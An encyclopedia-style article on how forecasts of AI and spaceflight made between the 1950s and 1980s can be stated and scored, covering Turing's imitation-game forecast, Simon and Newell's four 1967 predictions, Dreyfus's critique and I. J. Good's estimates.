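# Forecasts of AI and space travel from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the claim that human-level AI is always 20 to 30 years away

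## How an old forecast is stated and scored

Between 1950 and 1990, computer scientists, space engineers, government planners and film-makers gave dates for machines that could think as well as people, permanent stations in orbit, bases on the Moon and crewed flights to Mars. Most of those dates have now passed, so they can be checked. One reason to check them is a saying that grew up around the forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), that a machine with human abilities is always twenty or thirty years away. People who repeat it usually mean that we should discount the dates experts give now. Whether they are right depends on details that a quick list of failed forecasts leaves out, such as what exactly the forecaster claimed, how confidently, and whether the words were a forecast at all.

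### From Turing's paper to Apollo 11

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a digital computer could pass for a person in conversation, and made a forecast for about fifty years ahead. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people and two months to study artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The workshop was held in summer 1956 and gave the field its name.

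Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal that was plausible at the time. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was more guarded. In 1960 he expected people and computers to think in partnership for about 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that this period might last 10 years or 500.

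Progress in space was faster and easy for everyone to see. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds (83 kg) and carried only a radio transmitter, but NASA's *65 Years Ago* recounts that the shock led to hearings in Congress and, within a year, to the opening of NASA, the American civilian space agency. The first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, rose about four feet from the pad and exploded. On 12 April 1961 the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, in a flight that NASA's *Yuri Gagarin* (2018) puts at 108 minutes. On 20 July 1969 Neil Armstrong stepped from the Apollo 11 lander onto the Moon. Anyone making forecasts that summer had seen spaceflight go from the first satellite to a crewed lunar landing in under twelve years, and at that pace Mars did not look far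 off.

### Forecasts, plans, possibilities and stories

Collections of old predictions tend to mix four kinds of statement. A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain year, whoever brings it about. A plan is a commitment to do something by a certain year if someone pays for it. A conditional claim is only that something is technically possible, so it can be true even if nobody ever builds it. A fictional setting has a date because a story has to take place at some time, as with the Moon base and talking computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

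President John F. Kennedy's speech to Congress on 25 May 1961 was almost purely a plan rather than a forecast. In the text, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, he asked legislators to "provide the funds" for landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the decade was out. He put the cost of the space programme he was requesting at 531 million dollars in the first year and an estimated seven to nine billion more over the next five, and said that it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. The landing came five months before the deadline, and NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview* gives the completion of Kennedy's goal as the flight's primary objective. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, Kennedy could ask for money to make his statement come true, so the success is evidence about resources and resolve more than about foresight. The same applies to failure,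 since the engineers may have judged the engineering correctly even if a legislature refuses the money and the project dies.

Conditional claims are harder to score. Turing's prediction includes the words "in about fifty years' time it will be possible". Read strictly, this is a claim about what programmers could do rather than what they would do. A successful demonstration would prove such a claim right, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, since perhaps nobody tried.

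In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) similarly divided AI predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans, and arguments about the field as a whole, such as a proof that AI is impossible. Only 95 of the 257 predictions in the database they used gave a timeline. Their idea of a plan is looser than Kennedy's. One of their examples is the claim that engineers could create AI by running a computer simulation made from a brain scan. This is closer to a conditional claim, since nobody had undertaken to do it.

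In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected expert opinion for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. They called their work "forecasting", by which they meant mapping out possible futures, and kept "predicting" for naming a single one. Still, they published a middle year for many developments, and those years are specific enough to check.

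### Terms for describing a forecast

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. A single system that could do the desk work of a lawyer, a chemist and a novelist would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not. Other wordings include Armstrong and Sotala's "human-comparable cognitive performance" and, in a 1972 survey of computer scientists, computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level. A machine could satisfy one wording years before another, so it matters which definition a forecaster used.

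A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it was made and the date it is about. For example, a forecast made in 1960 about 1980 has a horizon of twenty years.

A median date is either the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, or the middle answer in a group. If five people answer 1970, 1975, 1980, 1990 and 2050, the median is 1980, and it would still be 1980 if the last answer were 2500. The quartile range is the span of years containing the middle half of a group's answers.

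Gordon and Helmer used both senses of the median. Each expert assigned probabilities to a series of future periods, and the researchers worked out the year when that expert thought the chance reached 50%. They then reported the median and quartiles of those years. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median was 1975 and the quartile range was 1972 to 1988, so a quarter of the experts expected an even chance before 1972 and a quarter expected it after 1988. The range extends three years before the median and thirteen years after it, which a single quoted date doesn't show.

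A later reader sometimes helps determine a forecast's median date. To make the predictions in their database comparable, Armstrong reduced each to one year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the median expert's date when a source collected several opinions. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligent AI, he used that date for human-level AI. He had to judge how to read phrases such as "within thirty years", which can describe either a span or a deadline.

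Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of forecasts that come true. Someone who attaches 70% confidence to a hundred forecasts is well calibrated if about seventy of them come true. Muehlhauser (2017) gives *The Year 2000* as an example of poor calibration. In this 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely before the century ended, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. A later panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thinks the rest of the book's text counts against a kinder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that each innovation had a good chance.

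Most old forecasts do not allow even this much. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that long-range forecasters often gave no degree of confidence, or used words like "possibly" and "likely", which different readers interpret very differently. Without a stated confidence, a forecaster's results are hard to judge, because having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure and a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. Difficulty also matters, because a forecaster can build a good record by predicting only what everyone already expects.

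### Four verdicts

A dated forecast gets one of four verdicts. It is met on time if the event happened by the end of the year it named. It is met late if the event happened after that year, and the verdict includes the delay in years. It is not yet met if the event had not happened by December 2026. It is too vague to score if reasonable readings of its wording lead to different verdicts.

Suppose an engineer wrote in 1955 that a person would walk on the Moon by 1965. The forecast has a ten-year horizon, and its date was four years too early because the first landing came in 1969. Small changes to the forecast's wording can change its score.

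| What the engineer wrote in 1955 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A person will walk on the Moon by 1965 | Met late, by four years |
| A person will walk on the Moon by 1970 | Met on time |
| A person will walk on Mars by 1965 | Not yet met, 61 years after the date |
| Mankind will be at home in space by 1965 | Too vague to score |

A median date should be scored less strictly than a deadline, because the forecaster gave the event an even chance of happening later. If the event happens a few years after a group's median date but within the quartile range, the group did reasonably well. The same verdicts can apply to a plan, provided the scorer also checks whether the plan was funded. Fiction doesn't claim that its events will happen, so one can compare it with what people later built but can hardly mark it wrong.

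Vagueness is the most common obstacle in practice. Muehlhauser's 2019 essay compares a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. It is unclear whether a program would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or whether a chess program would count. Muehlhauser also lists the RAND weather item as vague, despite its exact-looking median and quartiles, because nobody had said how accurate a "reliable" forecast must be.

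Gordon and Helmer ran into the problem during their study. When they first asked about drugs to control personality, the median answer was 2050. They suspected that the experts were reading the question in different ways, so they reworded it to specify widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs. The new median was 2000, fifty years earlier. The panel's membership had also changed a little, so they did not attribute the whole shift to the wording.

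Other scorers have used different grades. Richard Albright, who assembled the panel on *The Year 2000*, used five, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Not Yet", to "What?" for one that left the judges wondering what the authors were thinking. He averaged the judges' grades and counted a forecast as accurate if it scored "Okay" or better. This method is workable, but averaging loses information, because a forecast that every judge marked "Not Yet" gets the same score as one that half of them called good and half called plain wrong.

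### Late successes and failures

A forecast that comes true late shows that the forecaster identified something people could build and wanted enough to build, and misjudged only the pace. An unmet forecast is harder to interpret, because the thing may be impossible, unwanted, or still on the way. Scoring both as "wrong" discards the more useful part of the record, which is the evidence about what people could build and wanted.

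Experts can be sure that something will happen but unsure when. Gordon and Helmer's panel, for example, agreed that chemical control of hereditary defects would come but disagreed about the date. Fye and colleagues (2013) found something similar when they checked a large body of technology forecasts against what had happened. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that had occurred. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Scoring only the dates therefore tends to undervalue experts.

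Predicted dates are much less accurate at longer horizons. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the success rates from the Fye study as about 38 to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for eleven years or more. The rate may well be lower still at twenty to thirty years, the range in the saying about AI, but hardly anyone has measured it. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead were so rare that at least one study removed them as outliers. Muehlhauser doubts the random-guess baseline that Fye and colleagues used, so it is hard to know whether 14% is a bad score or a fair one for difficult questions.

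An average delay calculated only from events that have happened also makes forecasters look more punctual than they were, because it leaves out the worst cases. The invented Mars forecast, for example, would be excluded even though it is already at least 61 years late, and its delay will keep growing until the event happens, if it ever does.

### Reading the quotation where it first appeared

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it is quoted accurately and in context. The Dartmouth proposal, for example, conjectures that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but gives no date. It also sets out a plan for two months' work in 1956 on topics including language, abstraction and self-improvement. It predicts only that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer. McCarthy and his colleagues never promised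 to build a thinking machine by September, but the proposal can be misread that way if a reader merges the conjecture, the plan and the prediction.

In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser found similar problems with two of the most quoted forecasts in the field. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he went on to describe the jobs in which people would keep an advantage. Marvin Minsky's supposed forecast of human-level intelligence in three to eight years comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article that misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald", and Minsky denied having said it.

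Even the authentic quotations are a skewed sample. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about the timing.

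## Alan Turing, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell: the first dated forecasts

Turing's forecast is unusually easy to check because he gave a date, a test and a pass mark. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to decide which is the person. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers that could store about 10⁹ digits to play this game well. After five minutes of questions, a typical interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling correctly which player was the person.

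In other words, by about 2000 a machine should be able to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Interrogators guessing at random would be wrong 50% of the time, so a machine could meet the forecast even if they did clearly better than chance.

This was not a forecast of human-level AI. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance at the test with no questions barred. Turing replied that it would be at least 100 years, which put the hard version of the test in 2052 or later. In 1950 he also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That prediction is too vague to score, since people say that a slow computer is "thinking" and mean very little by it.

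### The storage estimate

Turing measured storage in binary digits, so his 10⁹ is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The computer then running at Manchester could store about 165,000 bits. He cited estimates of the brain's capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, thought the lower ones more likely, and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of the total. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits.

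Turing estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of programme a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the programme if they discarded none of their work. Sixty people at that rate would produce about 1.1 billion digits, which matches his storage figure. He thought a faster method was desirable and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

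Turing's hardware forecast came true on time. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had a hard disk of ten gigabytes or more, at least eighty times the storage he predicted. But he also thought that a billion bits would be enough to play the game, and nobody has shown that. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that have since done well at it, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times his figure. A much smaller program might also do well, but the successes so far suggest that he greatly underestimated the storage needed.

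### The conversation test

No machine had met the conversation part of Turing's forecast by 2000. From 1991, the Loebner Prize offered money to programs that could fool a panel of judges. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the organisers awarded smaller prizes each year but never the grand prize, which they reserved for a robust pass, and that the contest ended in 2020.

The best test so far is by Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They kept Turing's three-player format and five-minute limit. Each interrogator saw a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and had to say which was the person. The researchers registered their plan in advance and ran 1,023 games with two groups, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online through Prolific. They tested two strong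 language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in what the user types and answers from templates.

The two stronger models played under two sets of instructions. One only told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

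| System | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without character | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed templates | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without character | 21% |

Jones and Bergen set a stricter standard than Turing's. They counted a system as passing if interrogators could not pick out the person more often than chance, and the two strong models met that standard only when they were instructed to play a character. They met Turing's 30% standard with or without those instructions. The need for instructions is a limit on what the models can do unaided, but it doesn't count against Turing's forecast, which was about what people could programme a computer to do.

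*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. Even with this longer conversation, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

The forecast was met 25 years late if this experiment is the first to count, but there are earlier candidates. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled 33% of its judges. That is above Turing's threshold, but there were only thirty judges, so two fewer wrong judgements would have put the result below it. The character also made poor English and patchy knowledge easier to excuse. In 2023 a large public experiment on humanornot.com found that people recognised a bot only 60% of the time. Each player talked to a single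 partner, which is easier for the machine because nobody compares it directly with a person.

Turing got the outcome roughly right, but passing the test turned out to be weaker evidence of thought than he hoped. ELIZA, which understands nothing, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o and came close to Turing's 30%. Most interrogators made small talk about daily life and opinions, and they tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that interrogators were not testing the mathematical and logical abilities he thinks Turing had in mind, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems.

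### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set much shorter deadlines for their forecasts. On 14 November 1957, Simon presented their joint work at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules and supply routes. The talk was printed the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

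Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most important decisions are not like that. In one of his examples, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words rather than numbers. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but don't guarantee a solution, and Simon said computers could now use them too.

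Simon's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that he and Newell had written with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that would lead to it, and used heuristics to avoid trying every possible chain of steps. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given. Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers, and music composed by the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois. But he warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few".

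On this basis he made four predictions for the next ten years. The fourth is sometimes shortened. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), for example, quotes it as saying that theories in psychology will be computer programs "or of qualitative statements", which almost any theory would satisfy. In the full version, the statements will be about the characteristics of computer programs.

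| By November 1967 | Closest match so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, 1997 | Met late, by 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Robbins problem, 1996, or the results of 2026 | Met late, by 29 or 59 years |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Imitation Bach, 1997 | Too vague to score; about 30 years late on a generous reading |
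| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | None on a strict reading | Not yet met, 59 years after the date |

In the same talk Simon said that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This part sounds like human-level AI, but he placed it only in a "visible future", not within the ten years.

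The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND, objected at once. His reply, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), sarcastically offers anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time a "Principle of Optimism", which is never to make negative predictions. A single success refutes the claim that machines will never do something, but a person who says they soon will can always ask for more time. Simon and Newell answered in the same journal with *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), which sums up Bellman's charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answers each in turn.

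### Chess

Chess programs were weak when Simon spoke. A group at Los Alamos had written one for a reduced board of six squares by six, and another, for the IBM 704 computer, had played two passable amateur games on a full board. One chess expert, whose recollections appear in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, had read about the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing and laughed at the prediction, because he knew too much about chess. (He remembered the talk as taking place in 1956, a year too early.)

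Ten years later the best programs could hold their own against amateurs in tournaments but were far weaker than the champion. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Sullivan (1997) pointed out that autumn, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that it wasn't an official title match. But Simon had allowed for rules barring computers, and Kasparov was widely regarded as the best player alive, so it seems fair to count the prediction as met thirty years late.

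Simon expected a program to play well by examining a few promising moves, as people do. Deep Blue, which fulfilled the forecast, used a good deal of chess knowledge but relied on special hardware that examined about 200 million positions a second. No computer of 1967 came close to that speed, so meeting the ten-year date required heuristics good enough to make up for slow machines, and nobody found them.

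### Theorems

The theorem prediction requires a computer to discover, as well as prove, a theorem that is both new and important. Each early success failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

The Logic Theorist proved theorems that had already been published. Around 1959 a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter found an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300, though the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. The result was new and important, but people had devised the argument.

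The last century's best candidate for fulfilling the prediction came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States solved the Robbins problem. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether a certain short list of equations defines the same structure as Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. The program proved that it does. Sullivan noted that the program did not discover the statement, since Robbins had supplied the question. If we overlook this and count the theorem as important, the prediction came true 29 years late.

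The doubts about importance disappeared in 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as points are added to a plane. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

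In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved using AI. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025.

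Strictly speaking, the Erdős result fits Simon's wording better than the Riemann proof does, because Erdős had guessed wrong and the model had to find out what was true before it could prove it. Riemann had already said what was true, and only the proof was missing. People still chose most of the questions. In October, OpenAI's model worked from a list of about 4,000 problems (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). Even so, denying now that the prediction has come true would be pedantic. Someone who insists on all three conditions can count it as met in 2026, 59 years late.

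### Music and psychology

Simon's music prediction depends on critics, but he did not say which critics, how many, or what they would have to write. By 1957 a "competent judge" had already told him that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting. A plausible later date for the prediction's fulfilment is 1997. That November, George Johnson reported in the *New York Times* that an audience at the University of Oregon had listened to three pieces in the style of Bach, one of them genuine, and had mistaken a piece composed by David Cope's program EMI for the real Bach. The audience was not a panel of critics, and imitating Bach well is not the same as writing something new that people value, so the thirty-year delay is only a rough guide.

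The psychology prediction was about how scientists would work, and Simon meant it literally. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs which simulate human thought are theories, just as the differential equations of physics are. Psychologists have since written many such programs, and much of their vocabulary, such as the storage and retrieval of memories, comes from computing. If using that vocabulary is enough to make a theory a statement "about" programs, a large part of the field qualifies. But most psychological theories are still verbal or statistical, and nobody could run them on a computer as they stand. On the stricter reading, which seems closer to what Simon meant, the prediction has not come true.

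In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to Simon to ask for the source of the chess prediction. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon calls the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and says that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. He had a good case on chess if success means identifying things that computers would eventually do. But he had predicted that all four would happen within ten years, and none did.

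### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon made his most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". He reprinted it in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and later writers often give only the 1965 date, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Taken alone, the forecast goes beyond human-level AI because it includes manual work.

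The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would have in 1980, and Simon's answer relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or make 2 repairs, and a person can process 5 invoices or make 1 repair. The machine is better at both. But in the time it takes to make one repair, the machine could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only 5, so the two get more done if the person makes the repairs. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that no one had reduced to a routine, and in services where people deal with each other face to face.

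Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI at all, since Simon thought people would remain relatively better at so many things. This is a fair warning against reading the sentence as a prediction of mass unemployment, but it weakens the forecast less than it first appears to, because comparative advantage applies even when machines can do everything, as the invoice example shows. Simon also separated the technological question from the economic one, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". His technological claim should be taken literally, and it is still unmet 46 years after its 1980 deadline, because no machine can yet do every kind of physical work that people do.

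### Dreyfus's criticism

By the mid-1960s Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was checking these predictions against the results. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through this contact to assess its AI research, which Newell and Simon led. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), opens with Simon's four predictions.

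Dreyfus found the same pattern in every branch of the field: an early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. After the Logic Theorist, for instance, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, which suggested that the heuristics had not been the important part. In 1960 Gelernter said that hardly any expert would doubt that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this had not happened by 1963. Five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation over ten years, and the main result was a better understanding of how complicated language is.

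He traced the trouble to three things that people do and the programs of the time could not:

- **Using information at the edge of attention.** A chess player looks at the board and notices that a rook is undefended, without checking the pieces one by one. Only then does the player start to work through moves. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and thought that programs could only count out.
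- **Telling what is essential from what is not.** Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its proofs by ignoring unimportant differences between formulas. Dreyfus pointed out that the authors had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. In his view they had done the part that required insight.
- **Tolerating ambiguity.** He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in machine translation. A child is looking for his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all the facts of this kind that it might need.

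Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could manage rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as checkers. He said they would make only limited progress in complex formal tasks, such as chess, and none in everyday tasks, such as understanding ordinary language. Everyday tasks, he said, would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and the brain was the only example so far.

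Dreyfus also attacked how the field measured its progress. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, whoever first got up a tree had made "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". The climber is closer to the Moon, but he can't get there by climbing. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that a simple program that works is already the start of a useful thinking machine. According to the article, researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to check multiplies with each step the program looks ahead.

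Dreyfus was right about much of this. No computer had won the chess championship by 1967, and he was justified in saying two years earlier that this was nowhere in sight. The methods of the time did not develop into systems that understood language. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading the paper he thought its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had also expressed doubts. He said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function, a description that fits today's neural networks fairly well.

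But neural networks run on digital computers, and this is where Dreyfus went wrong. Language models now handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's without trouble, using what they have learned from enormous amounts of text instead of searching a list of facts about boxes and pens. Dreyfus had agreed with Bar-Hillel that a good translator would have to learn about the world, but he thought that learning a language depended on the same human abilities that digital computers lacked. Muehlhauser reads him more kindly, taking "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Some passages support that reading, but it is harder to reconcile with Dreyfus's statement that everyday tasks need a different kind of machine.

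His view of chess has held up least well. He wrote that because a program must discard some lines of play unexamined, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He admitted that for chess this was a practical obstacle, since a machine could in principle work out the whole game. A machine has since beaten the world champion by examining only a tiny part of the possible lines of play.

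### The replies from AI researchers

In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt and colleagues, an embarrassment that AI researchers greatly enjoyed. The loss showed that his view of computer chess was out of date, but not that his report had been wrong about the programs of 1965. It also did not fulfil Simon's forecast, whose deadline passed that November.

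The most detailed reply is Papert (1968), *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote angrily that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus had relied on early papers and on a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old beat a program that was not yet fully debugged. Papert denied that the field was stagnating. He argued that its move from quick demonstrations to specialised technical problems could look like a halt to an outsider, and compared it to aircraft engineering, where engineers no longer build whole aeroplanes by themselves.

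Papert also defended Simon against the charge of hiding his difficulties, and he seems to have been right. Much of Dreyfus's evidence came from the researchers' own publications. In one of them, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the play of all the chess programs, including their own, mediocre. Newell kept working on the problem, and the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes him as concentrating more and more on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

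The replies were weaker on the main question of whether the methods would lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly answered the criticism, and often misrepresented it when they did. Papert said he was debating only the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions.

His best argument was that even if every failure so far showed that a task was too much for the machines in use, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do it. Dreyfus, he wrote, took account of "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704 of the 1950s, an increase larger than either figure.

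Chess programs that searched through moves were a real first step, even though they played badly in 1965, and most of what they needed was more speed. A translation program with a faster machine and a bigger dictionary would still have been unable to work out which meaning of "pen" was intended in "The box was in the pen." Progress in translation had to wait for programs that learned from examples, and these needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1960s. Both kinds of program were failing when Dreyfus wrote, and it was hard to tell from the failures which one mainly needed a faster computer.

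## I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the 1972 survey of computer scientists

Herbert Simon still defended his 1957 predictions four decades later, but the British mathematician I. J. Good, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, revised his own. Good published four estimates between 1959 and 1970, so we can see how one forecaster's predicted date moved later.

### Good's four estimates

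Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with a central date of 1979. He didn't say how likely the true date was to fall within that range.

The guess also applied only if someone built the machine within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put that chance at 60%, and 1979 was the median of his guess, he was giving an artificial brain only a 30% chance of existing by that year. His overall median date would then have been some years later.

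Good wanted a date because he was considering how much money to spend on artificial brains. The main argument against a quick success was the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used. But he thought that within ten years electronic parts might be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. He also thought engineers could choose intelligently, unlike evolution, which had been blind and wasteful. He knew that the evidence was thin. Much of his paper is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and he remarked that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about it. Still, he guessed that efficient thinking machines would eventually combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. That was a good guess, since today's neural networks run on digital computers and begin their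 training from random settings.

Good also argued that a capable enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. He expected an artificial brain to be of little use until it was close to a critical size, when the world would quickly go from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore expected human-level AI and machines far beyond it to arrive at almost the same time.

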